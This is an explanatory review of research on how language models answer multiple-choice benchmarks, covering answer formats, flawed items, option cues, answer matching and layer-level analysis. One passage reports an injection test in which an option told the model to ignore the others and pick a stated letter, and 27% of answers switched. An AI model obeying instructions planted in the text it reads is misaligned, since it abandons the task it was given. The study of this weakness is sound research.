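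The students' marks also varied in ways that don't show in the accuracy figures. Gemma 2's judged accuracy on ARC barely moved across the templates, but 7 of its 50 answers were marked right under some templates and wrong under others. Its answers may have changed on more than those 7 questions, because switching from one wrong option to another doesn't change the mark. The share of questions with varying marks rises from ARC to OpenBookQA to GPQA, the hardest of the three. With only 50 questions per benchmark, the difference between ARC and OpenBookQA could easily be chance, but the much higher share on GPQA fits the link between errors and flips on MMLU and ARC.

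## Experiments that remove the question or the options

Researchers delete part of an item to learn what the model based its answer on. A flip rate shows only that the answer is unstable. If the model still picks the right option without the question, something in the options reveals the answer. If it fails without the options, either the question has no single answer without them or they helped the model find the answer.

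A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. When the options are removed, a low score may come from the grading, since someone has to decide whether a free answer matches the official one.

### Faulty items in HellaSwag

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis et al., 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set against a list of faults. Evaluators normally use this part of the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of items with each fault, overall and by passage source.

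| Fault | All items | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language errors in the passage | 30.9 | 46.1 | 23.6 |
| Language errors in the correct ending | 24.1 | 17.3 | 27.3 |
| Language errors in at least one wrong ending | 68.6 | 54.6 | 75.2 |
| Nonsense in at least one wrong ending | 85.1 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| More than one ending fits | 8.0 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Correct ending makes no sense after the passage | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
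| A wrong ending fits best | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

One wrong ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Such text appears because a 2018 model wrote the wrong endings.

The difference in language errors between correct and wrong endings is smaller than it looks, because each item has three wrong endings and only one correct ending. If each wrong ending had the same 24.1% error rate as the correct endings, about 56% of items would have an error in at least one wrong ending. The observed share is 68.6%, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 32% per wrong ending.

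Some of these figures are unreliable. Two people also checked 100 items and listed any other endings that fitted equally well, but their lists overlapped by only 7%. Gemini's lists overlapped with each of theirs by 3%, so the 8.0% for items where more than one ending fits is little more than a guess. The two people agreed only 40% of the time on whether the wrong endings contained nonsense, which is worse than chance. Gemini's answers matched one person's on 79% of items and the other's on 47%. The rates in the last three rows may be too low because Gemini's prompt stated which ending was officially correct.

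Items with nonsense in a wrong ending seem easier. In the cloze format, Llama 3.2 1B scored 64% on them and 62% on the whole set, which implies about 50% on the remaining items. Some of that difference probably comes from the source of the items, because WikiHow items are easier for every model and more often have nonsense in a wrong ending.

### HellaSwag without the passage

Chizhov and colleagues then deleted the passage and had ten models score the four endings alone. They also tested two of the models with all four endings in a numbered list, which is the letter format with numbers as labels. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of the margin above chance that remains without the passage.

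| Model | Format | With passage | Without passage | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | cloze | 62 | 47 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | cloze | 84 | 62 | 63% |
| OLMo 2 32B | cloze | 87 | 65 | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | numbered list | 92 | 70 | 67% |
| OLMo 2 32B | numbered list | 86 | 50 | 41% |

On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when the passage was removed. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the passage plays no decisive role in those cases. This conclusion is too strong, because two unrelated guesses among four endings agree 25% of the time, and an answer can also stay the same when the passage and the wording of the endings both favor it. In the table, including the passage still raises scores by 15 to 36 points.

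The models also tend to succeed on the same items. Without the passage, all ten models answered the same 18% of items correctly, compared with about 0.04% if their successes were independent. No model was right on another 25% of the items.

Memorised test items could produce a similar pattern. Chizhov and colleagues argue against this explanation because many wrong answers also stayed the same, and the items with unchanged answers were no closer to HellaSwag's training set than the others. They acknowledge they cannot rule out memorisation in models whose training data are secret.

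### Why length and fluency affect cloze scores directly

A cloze score depends on every token in an answer, so a misspelled word lowers the score of a correct answer even if the mistake is irrelevant to the question. In the letter format, a spelling mistake affects the score only if it changes which label the model chooses.

On HellaSwag items with a language error in the correct ending, the two larger models did worse than they did overall with cloze, but not with the numbered list. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 79% with cloze, 5 points below its overall cloze score, and 93% with the list, one point above its overall list score. OLMo 2 32B scored 4 points below its overall score with cloze and matched it with the list.

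Answer length also affects scores. The first words of a text are hard to predict, and later words become easier as the context grows. Suppose the first token of an answer has a log-probability of −6, the second −4 and every later one −1. An answer of four tokens then has a raw score of −12 and one of eight tokens has −16, so raw scoring favours the short answer. Per token, the scores are −3 and −2, which favours the long one. Chizhov and colleagues found both tendencies in HellaSwag, and scores per byte (nearly the same as per character) also varied with length.

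With per-token scoring, Llama 3.2 1B was right on 72% of the items where the correct ending was the longest and on 59% of the others. This preference for long endings makes some items easier and others harder, but it barely changes the average score because the correct ending is the longest in 23% of the items, close to the 25% expected by chance. A preference for fluent text does raise the score, because the correct endings have fewer errors than the wrong ones.

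### How often the options outweigh the question

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measured how often a model's preference among the options matters more than the question. They scored every option twice, once with the question and once with an empty string in its place. They then divided the gap between the top two options' scores into the part present without the question and the part the question added.

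For example, suppose two answers score −10 and −12 with the question and −14 and −15.5 without it. The first answer leads by 2 points with the question and 1.5 without it, so the question adds 0.5 to the lead. Cho and colleagues would count this as a choice driven by the options. They call the share of such choices "choice sensitivity".

Across Qwen, Llama and Mistral models on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the share was about 50% to 60% in the cloze format and 20% to 40% in the letter format. Dividing by the number of tokens did not lower the share and sometimes raised it on ARC-Challenge. Larger models had lower shares, most clearly in the cloze format. Adding an instruction such as "Answer the given question" helped much more on HellaSwag than on the other two benchmarks.

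The measure somewhat understates the role of the question because it compares only the top two options, and the question may already have eliminated the other two.

Cho and colleagues also report how often each kind of choice was right for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU. The table converts their figures, using raw probabilities for cloze.

| Format | Main influence | Share of answers | Accuracy on those answers |
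|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | question | 48% | 59% |
| Cloze | options | 52% | 32% |
| Letter | question | 76% | 70% |
| Letter | options | 24% | 60% |

In the cloze format, the options drive half of the model's answers, and those answers are right only slightly more often than random guesses. The wording of the options mostly misleads the model. In the letter format, the options drive fewer answers, and most of those are right. The model's overall accuracy is 45% with cloze and 68% with letters, so misleading wording plausibly causes much of the gap.

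Cho and colleagues tested the same weakness by replacing one wrong option with irrelevant text. On HellaSwag, the Llama model chose the ending "Hello, everyone." on 93% of the items when scored by raw cloze probability, and its accuracy fell by 54 points. On ARC-Challenge, a longer greeting with a high probability per token accounted for 41% of the answers under per-token scoring.

The letter format has its own weakness, which is that models can follow instructions placed in the options. When an option was replaced with an instruction to ignore the others and a claim that a particular letter was the best answer, the model switched 27% of its MMLU answers to that option and its accuracy fell by about 12 points.

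As a remedy, Cho and colleagues propose a new score, the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question:

NPSQ = [ln P(x | Q, C) − ln P(x | C)] ÷ [−ln P(x | C)],

where x is the answer, Q the question and C whatever the prompt contains about the options. In the cloze format, the numerator is a form of PMI. The denominator is the largest gain the question could produce, since a log-probability cannot rise above zero. An answer that starts at −10 and rises to −4 scores 0.6.

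With NPSQ, fewer than 0.2% of the cloze answers switched to the greetings. Cloze accuracy rose compared with the usual scores, while letter-format accuracy fell slightly. Preferences among the options therefore widen the gap between the formats by lowering cloze scores and raising letter scores.

### Answering from the options alone

A letter prompt without the question tests whether a model can find the answer by comparing the options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave such prompts to Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that is most often correct. The best result was Llama's 58.5% on HellaSwag,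 33 points above that baseline.

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Memorisation.** They kept the question but made the options useless, for example by printing the correct answer four times. A model that had memorised the test could still give the right letter, but the models hardly ever beat the baseline.
- **Suspicious wording in single options.** They showed each option alone and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than showing the options together, so the models must also have compared them. If three options are odd numbers and one is even, for instance, the even number stands out.
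- **Guessing the question.** They had the model write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC, they examined 43 cases where Llama had written an answerable question and picked the right option. In 42% of these, its question had the same meaning as the original.

The last result suggests that success without the question is not always a shortcut, since a model that works out from four minerals that the question is about hardness is using knowledge of science. Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found similar behaviour in models trained to reason at length. When these models saw only the options, reasoning raised their accuracy about half the time, and their written reasoning included attempts to infer the missing question.

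Training a model on the options alone better shows how many cues a benchmark contains. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, the small model T5-Large reached 72.1% on HellaSwag after such training but stayed near the baseline on ARC. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the newer Qwen3 4B the same way. It scored 87% on unseen HellaSwag items and 39% on MMLU. Corrected for chance, these scores are 83% and 19%.

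GoldenSwag, a cleaner subset of HellaSwag selected by Chizhov and colleagues, made the answers harder to guess from a prompt without the passage. However, Qwen3 4B still scored 93% on it after training on the options. Removing obvious faults evidently left other differences between the human-written and machine-written endings.

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has a similar problem. Its developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the total to ten per question. Qwen3 4B scored 41% when given only the options, where guessing would give 10%. Corrected for guessing, its score is 34%, well above the 19% for the original MMLU.

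The evidence on ARC conflicts. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) gave 27 models only the options and let them reason before answering. Every model beat guessing on ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, the most vulnerable benchmarks in the study. OpenBookQA was also tested and was less vulnerable.

T5 may have failed on ARC because it had too little data, since ARC has fewer than 8,000 questions in total and HellaSwag has 70,000. The failure may also mean that ARC's options contain few simple patterns, and that the larger models succeed by using their knowledge of science to guess the question. HellaSwag's cues are easier to classify, because T5 learned them from the endings alone and the wrong endings are machine-written.

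### The same question in four forms

A question without its options needs another answer format. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice items as true/false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions. The items came from MMLU, MMLU-Pro, the graduate-level science tests GPQA and SuperGPQA, and two Chinese exam collections, C-Eval and CMMLU.

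Four language models screened 80,694 items. An item stayed only if at least three of the models judged that it made sense without its options, had a unique answer and could be graded automatically. This left 30,669 items, or 38%, and later checks of the rewriting reduced them to 15% of the original set. The screening removed questions that begin with "which of the following" and have no single answer without the list, and questions with options such as "all of the above". The results therefore describe the items least likely to need their options.

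Every item has three differently worded versions in each of the four forms. A model solves a form if it gets at least two of the three versions right. Liu and colleagues then count the items solved in at least one form and the items solved in all four. They define cross-format robustness as

robustness = items solved in all four forms ÷ items solved in at least one form.

Accuracy varied substantially between forms and benchmarks, and a model that solved an item in one form often failed it in another. The main results pool the six benchmarks, so they include no separate figure for MMLU. The table shows the percentage of items that GLM4 9B, an open model, solved before and after different kinds of training.

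| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Blank | Open | At least one form | All four forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 76.7 | 12.08 |
| All items in four forms | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 92.2 | 19.61 |
| 30% of items in four forms, chosen at random | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 90.4 | 16.95 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 81.6 | 12.09 |

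The models in the last two rows received the same amount of training. More multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not raise the share of items solved in all four forms. Training on several forms raised that share from 12.08% to 19.61%, and from 6.69% to 13.44% with Llama 3.1 8B.

The rise in items GLM4 solved in all four forms came about equally from higher accuracy on its weakest form, filling the blank, and greater consistency across forms. A model cannot solve more items in all four forms than it solves in its weakest one. Before training, GLM4 filled the blank correctly for 24.8% of items and solved about half of those in every other form too. After training, it filled the blank correctly for 32.5% of items and solved 60% of those in every other form.

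The robustness ratio, which rose from 16% to 21%, probably understates how consistent models are. A model guessing at random would solve half of the true/false items, and guessing on the multiple-choice versions would raise the share solved in at least one form to between 51% and 58%, depending on the number of options. Many items may therefore be in the denominator only because of lucky guesses, which the model could not be expected to repeat in an open answer.

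Errors in the rewriting lower the ratio further. Three people rated a sample of the new versions, which averaged 92% for keeping the original answer and 91% for making sense on their own. With twelve versions of each item, even a small error rate can stop a model from solving all four forms.

### Open answers and answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose a simpler test, called answer matching, that needs only one new form. The model answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model decides whether the response means the same as the official answer. The options cannot influence the answer because the model being tested never sees them, whereas in Hanna and Feng's tests it sees them when it does the matching itself.

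They first checked the method on MATH, a set of competition problems, because a program can grade its answers reliably. They used Scott's π to measure how closely each way of grading Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with that program. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges the response without the official answer | 0.72 |
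| Qwen3 1.7B matches the response to the official answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matches the response to the official answer | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice and the program gave different results, the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer by itself. Listing the options helps with such problems because a miscalculated result may not be among them, so the model can notice the mistake and try again. The model can also test each option in the problem.

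Chandak and colleagues replaced multiple choice with answer matching, in which a model checks an open answer against the reference answer, and the rankings of several models changed significantly. People graded the open answers for MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and recent matching models agreed with them about as well as the people agreed with each other. The study included only questions specific enough to have one answer without the options, so these results also leave out the questions that depend most on the options.

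Estimates of how much the options help vary widely. In Raman and colleagues' study, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning. Some of that gain comes from guessing, but nearly every model still did better with options after a correction for guessing. Simply choosing the option closest to their own answer accounted for about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with options.

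The gap would probably be a different size on MMLU as a whole. Raman and colleagues graded open answers with rules that compare numbers and formulas, so their comparison covers only questions whose answers can be checked that way. It also includes several sets of mathematics and programming problems, where a list of possible answers is especially useful.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reports a smaller figure for MMLU. Its author gave five leading models the same items as both multiple-choice and open questions. The safety tests cover sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), social bias (BBQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Higher scores are better in every row.

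| Test | Multiple choice | Open | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |
| Factual recall about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 83.0 | 99.2 | +16.2 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |

The author argues that lenient grading cannot explain the higher safety scores, because it would have raised the two knowledge scores too. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since lenient grading could have hidden part of the loss on MMLU. The results show that removing the options does not always make a test harder. On a test of misconceptions, a model may choose a popular mistake from the list that it would not have written itself.

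### How the benchmarks differ

HellaSwag has by far the strongest hidden cues of the three kinds of benchmark, and they raise cloze scores. Language models assign high probability to fluent text, and HellaSwag's correct endings are more fluent than the machine-written wrong ones. The same preference lowers cloze scores on OpenBookQA, which would explain why correcting for it with PMI raised GPT-3's score there but lowered its HellaSwag score in Holtzman and colleagues' tests. MMLU resembles OpenBookQA in this respect, since cloze answers driven by the options are right only 32% of the time.

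The benchmarks also need their options for different reasons. An open version of HellaSwag would have no single right answer, because many endings fit any passage. But a model doesn't have to see the endings together, and scoring them one at a time works well. In the science sets and MMLU, some questions ask for the best item on a list and make little sense without the list. Borchmann estimated that 21% to 31% of ARC questions are like this. Raman and colleagues used a simple filter to find questions that stand alone, and it removed 41% of MMLU-Pro. The filter was crude, because it also rejected every question written as an unfinished sentence. OpenBookQA has many of these, and they can often be answered without the options.

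Hidden cues cannot explain every advantage of the cloze format. Chizhov and colleagues ran their test with Gemma 3 12B on two other benchmarks that tend to favour cloze.

| Benchmark | With question | Without question | Share of margin above chance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2 | 64.6 | 73% |
| PIQA | 86.4 | 77.1 | 74% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9 | 49.8 | 0% |

The answer options alone reveal about as much in PIQA as in HellaSwag, but they reveal nothing in WinoGrande. Gemma's WinoGrande score was low even with the full sentence, so it had little room to fall, but the benchmark's design also supports this conclusion. The usual cloze version scores the same words for both answers, so neither gets an advantage from being longer or more fluent. All 15 of Gu and colleagues' base models still scored higher on WinoGrande with cloze than with answer letters.

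## Evidence from training and from inside the models

A model that scores badly when it must answer with a letter may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may be unable to match the right answer to its letter. The second problem is a limitation of the model, and better training should fix it on every benchmark. Studies of models during training, and of their internal computations, show that the ability to match answers to letters can appear quite suddenly, and that a model can have it and still make many errors on HellaSwag.

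### Which models can use labels

Robinson and colleagues tested symbol binding on 100 OpenBookQA questions using their proportion of plurality agreement, the share of orderings of the answer options in which a model picks its most frequent answer. With four options, this share is at least 25%.

Codex and the larger of two InstructGPT models had by far the highest agreement. OpenAI had made both by training GPT-3 further, Codex on computer code and InstructGPT on following instructions. GPT-3's agreement was about half as high. GPT-2, the smaller InstructGPT model and CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, were all close to 25%. Evidently, neither code alone nor instruction training was enough to give a small model high agreement. Solved examples in the prompt raised agreement, most noticeably for GPT-3.

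The models with high agreement were also the ones that did better with letters. The table gives accuracy with five examples, using the best of three cloze scores. RACE-m is a reading test for middle-school pupils.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, cloze | GPT-3, letter | InstructGPT, cloze | InstructGPT, letter | Codex, cloze | Codex, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4 | 41.4 | 58.4 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
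| StoryCloze | 76.4 | 70.8 | 82.4 | 97.6 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m | 57.2 | 50.2 | 66.8 | 89.6 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

Between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the cloze score on OpenBookQA rose by 1 point and the letter score by 36. The extra training probably taught the model little science, so most of the gain in the letter score must come from using the list of answer options better. On StoryCloze, a continuation task, the cloze score rose by 6 points and the letter score by 27.

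### When the skill appears in training

Gu and colleagues tested the April 2024 version of OLMo 7B on MMLU throughout its training. Its letter score stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion training tokens, while its cloze score was already above chance and rising. The letter score then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. A developer who tested only with letters would have seen no progress over those first 400 billion tokens, although the model was learning facts that MMLU tests.

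Small models often have trouble answering multiple-choice questions by letter, but longer training helps, according to *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The report compares base and instruction-trained versions of several models with one to two billion parameters. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B improved greatly on lettered MMLU during instruction training. Models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens improved little or not at all, because they could already answer by letter. Gamayun's developers had the budget for only 2.6 trillion tokens, so they trained this skill separately. They used another model to write four multiple-choice questions about each web document in a set, and they varied the labels and separators.

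These results are all for MMLU. For HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, the closest evidence to a training curve is a comparison of two versions of OLMo 7B. The table, with data from Gu and colleagues, gives the better of the two formats for each.

| Benchmark | First OLMo 7B | April 2024 version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 46.4 (cloze) | 66.9 (letter) | +20.5 |
| Social IQa | 56.5 (cloze) | 76.1 (letter) | +19.6 |
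| CommonsenseQA | 70.8 (cloze) | 85.8 (letter) | +15.0 |
| MMLU | 40.5 (cloze) | 54.4 (letter) | +13.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.8 (cloze) | 68.6 (letter) | +12.8 |
| WinoGrande | 68.5 (cloze) | 73.6 (cloze) | +5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 78.9 (cloze) | 83.6 (letter) | +4.7 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 (cloze) | 80.1 (cloze) | +2.0 |
| PIQA | 78.5 (cloze) | 80.3 (cloze) | +1.8 |

The newer version scores higher with letters than with cloze on OpenBookQA but not on HellaSwag, so letters overtake cloze at different points on the two benchmarks. This does not prove that the model learns to use letters later on HellaSwag, because its cloze score there was already 78% and the letter score must rise much further to exceed it. The developers also changed the training data between the two versions. Tracking a single model's scores during training would avoid this confound.

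### Whether both formats use the same knowledge

The usual explanation of these curves is that a model first learns facts and then learns to answer with letters, after which it can report the same facts in either format. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this explanation on 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments musicians play. They asked Olmo 3 7B about each fact in six forms, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice, at 105 points in its training.

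If all six forms draw on one store of facts, a fact should become available in a given form, such as multiple choice, as soon as the model can retrieve it in another form and can handle the given form in general. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this prediction, the fact did not become available by the expected time. The share was 50.3% for a model with 32 billion parameters. Facts that the model could produce in its own words usually became available in the other forms too, but facts that it could only recognise often did not become available for writing.

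These percentages depend on the definition of a retrieved fact. Elhelo and colleagues counted a fact as retrieved if the probability of the answer's first token, corrected for chance, averaged more than 0.6 over several wordings of the question. With a threshold of 0.8, the share for the larger model fell to 33.5%. A benchmark requires only that the right option score higher than the others, so a model could answer a question correctly even if the fact counted as missing here.

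They also used a search program on OLMo 2 7B and three other models to find small sets of components whose removal would damage only one fact in one form. For the official languages of countries, removing such a set from OLMo 2 7B cut accuracy on the targeted combination of fact and form by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other forms, changed by at most 8%. The search favored sets that spared the other forms, so the result does not show that the forms have nothing in common. The sets for multiple choice were harder to separate from the rest than those for filling in a blank.

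Part of a format gap may therefore come from facts that a model can retrieve in one format but not the other, even when it understands both formats. The size of this part is unknown for OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, because the facts in the experiment were much simpler than the items in either benchmark.

### Surface form competition

Poor symbol binding lowers letter scores. Cloze scores can also be too low, because common wordings such as "Bathtub" take probability from the wording on the answer list, such as "Whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In another of their examples, GPT-3 rates "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. If the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", GPT-3 rates "Canada" higher, because most of the probability for the right country goes to its more common names.

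An OpenBookQA item that Lee and colleagues print shows how easily this can happen. The question is what poison causes harm to, and the options are "a Tree", "a robot", "a house" and "a car". A model might well give high probability to "people" or "living things", which aren't among the options, and the correct option, "a Tree", also has a stray capital letter. In their HellaSwag example, people arrive by helicopter and start playing paintball, and each option is a whole clause about what they do next. Thousands of other clauses would fit, but they take probability from all four options, so they may affect the order of the four less.

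To test the idea, Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, a set of two-option questions about causes and effects. One item asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. Normally the evaluator compares the probabilities of the two reasons. The team instead put each reason first, as in "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each. The scored words are then identical, so no wording can compete with another.

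In the single example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" in the normal version lowered the log-probability of the reason from about −16 to −20, although the meaning hardly changed. In the reversed version, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either time.

The overall results give weaker support to Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition is the main reason for the low raw scores. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, raw scoring averaged 71.9% on the normal questions and 72.7% on the reversed ones. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. PMI averaged 74.8% on the normal questions, so it helped more than removing the competition did. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which could hide part of the benefit of removing competition, but PMI may also help for other reasons.

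### Probability on the listed answers

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit how much competition could matter. They add up the probabilities of all the listed answers:

M = P(a₁ | prompt) + P(a₂ | prompt) + ... + P(a_k | prompt).

They call M the probability mass on the answer choices. The remainder, 1 − M, is the most that competing wordings could hold.

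Their example is the question about submerging oneself in water, with two options. Suppose the model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The mass M on the two options is 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to other words for a puddle, the total for puddles would be 0.45, still below 0.55, so competition cannot have changed the answer. In general, competition cannot change the answer when 1 − M is smaller than the first option's lead over the second. When 1 − M is larger than the lead, it might.

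Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this mass for six models on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. They used three prompts: the cloze format, the letter format and a hybrid that lists the options without labels and scores the text of each. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA with one solved example and raw probabilities. The first three models are base models, and the others had further training.

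| Model | Mass, cloze | Mass, hybrid | Mass, letter | Accuracy, cloze | Accuracy, hybrid | Accuracy, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2% | 76% | 97% | 57.4 | 35.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 2% | 71% | 99% | 52.4 | 37.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 5% | 86% | 98% | 63.5 | 51.3 | 48.3 |
| InstructGPT (early version) | 6% | 84% | 98% | 65.3 | 60.6 | 51.3 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 10% | 99% | 100% | 69.0 | 87.8 | 86.8 |
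| text-davinci-003 | 14% | 93% | 100% | 71.4 | 79.8 | 79.4 |

Showing the options raised the total probability on the answer choices in every model, but it lowered accuracy in all three base models and in the early InstructGPT. When answering by letter, OPT put 97% of its probability on the five labels but did no better than guessing. It had learned that a letter should come next but not which one, so competition from other wordings cannot explain its low accuracy.

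Poor symbol binding explains only part of OPT's drop in accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 22 points when the options were listed without labels, and by another 17 when it had to answer with a letter. Unlabeled options don't require symbol binding, so the list itself must have caused the first drop. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that base models do best when given only the question because that format is closest to ordinary text.

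For the strong models, the hybrid helps separate the benefit of seeing the options from the benefit of answering with a letter. On OpenBookQA with two examples, text-davinci-003 scored 64.6% with PMI cloze, 78.0% with the hybrid and 81.6% with letters, so about four-fifths of the gain from cloze to letters comes from seeing the options. FLAN-T5 had similar results (60.6%, 81.2% and 84.2%), but its training had included both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

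Wiegreffe and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between mass and accuracy for each model, over the three prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples. A value of 1 means accuracy always rises as mass rises, and −1 means it always falls as mass rises.

| Benchmark | OPT 30B | GPT-3 Curie | GPT-3 Davinci | InstructGPT (early) | FLAN-T5 XXL | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.84 | −0.84 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
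| CommonsenseQA | −0.91 | −0.88 | −0.62 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.42 | −0.50 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sign of the correlation depends on the model for those at either end of the table, and on the benchmark for those in the middle. Davinci's correlation is negative on CommonsenseQA and positive on OpenBookQA. But these correlations use raw cloze scores, which are especially low on OpenBookQA. With two examples, Davinci scored 33.2% on OpenBookQA with raw cloze, 41.7% with letters and 58.7% with PMI cloze, so the positive correlation does not mean that letters were the best format for this model.

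In another test, the team removed the question from the prompt. On MMLU without solved examples, adding the list of options raised the average mass from almost zero to 67%, while adding the question raised it by 3 points. Adding the question raised accuracy by 12 points, compared with 6 for the list. A model can thus use the list to identify the allowed answers without being able to pick the right one.

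Wiegreffe and colleagues recommended cloze with normalisation for base models and letters for instruction-trained ones. That advice suited the models of 2023, but later base models such as Llama 3 70B do better with letters on most benchmarks, even without instruction training.

### A test of labels without any knowledge

On OpenBookQA, uncertainty about the science can also lower agreement between orders. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) removes that problem with a task whose prompt states the answer. For example, one prompt says that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists yellow, grey, blue and pink under the letters A to D. The model only has to find the letter beside "yellow". The test has 105 such items, each with three solved examples in the prompt.

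Every model tested, from the OLMo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, wrote the right colour 100% of the time when it wasn't given a list of options. Any error with the list is therefore due to the format. The researchers moved the correct answer through all four positions and used three sets of labels: A, B, C, D; 1, 2, 3, 4; and the random letters Q, Z, R, X. They scored each model by its accuracy on its worst set.

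Many models were perfect or nearly perfect on colours by this strict measure, but far from it on HellaSwag and MMLU. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the difficulty of the two benchmarks, not to symbol binding. Their argument convincingly rules out a general inability to use labels, which would also have caused errors on colours. But the same models may bind labels less well to longer options. A HellaSwag ending can be a whole sentence, while a colour is a single word that the prompt has just mentioned.

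The colour task also gives a cleaner training curve than MMLU. The July 2024 version of OLMo 7B rose from near chance to nearly 100% on the colour task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while some checkpoints that had mastered the task still scored poorly on the harder datasets. At about 4 million tokens per step, the rise took place between roughly 340 and 420 billion tokens, close to where the April version's letter score on MMLU rose above chance. The MMLU score therefore probably starts to rise when the model learns to use labels.

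### Following the choice through the layers

Wiegreffe and colleagues examined a model's layers to find where it selects an answer letter. OLMo 7B has 32 layers, which process a text in sequence. Each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text, and the next layer takes these hidden states as input. The model computes its prediction from the last layer's hidden state at the last position.

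Activation patching copies one of these states from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a question with the correct answer at A, and check that it chooses A.
2. Move the correct answer to B, run the model again, and check that it chooses B. Save the hidden state at the last position after every layer.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace the hidden state after one layer with the saved one.
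4. See whether the model now chooses B. Repeat this for each layer.

If the copied state makes the model choose B, that state must already contain the choice. In the instruction-trained OLMo 7B, copied states had this effect from layer 24 onwards, on colours and HellaSwag. Copying states from layers 22 and 23 had a small effect on HellaSwag. Copying a state from an earlier layer changed nothing, because the later layers could still take the answer from the original prompt.

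The team also converted the hidden state after each layer directly into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The score of the chosen letter rose mostly at layers 26 and 29 on the colours task, HellaSwag and MMLU. A few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, cause this rise. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer had a noticeable effect on the letters, and a single head produced most of the effect at layer 24. The important layers were different in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but within each of these models they were also the same for all three tasks.

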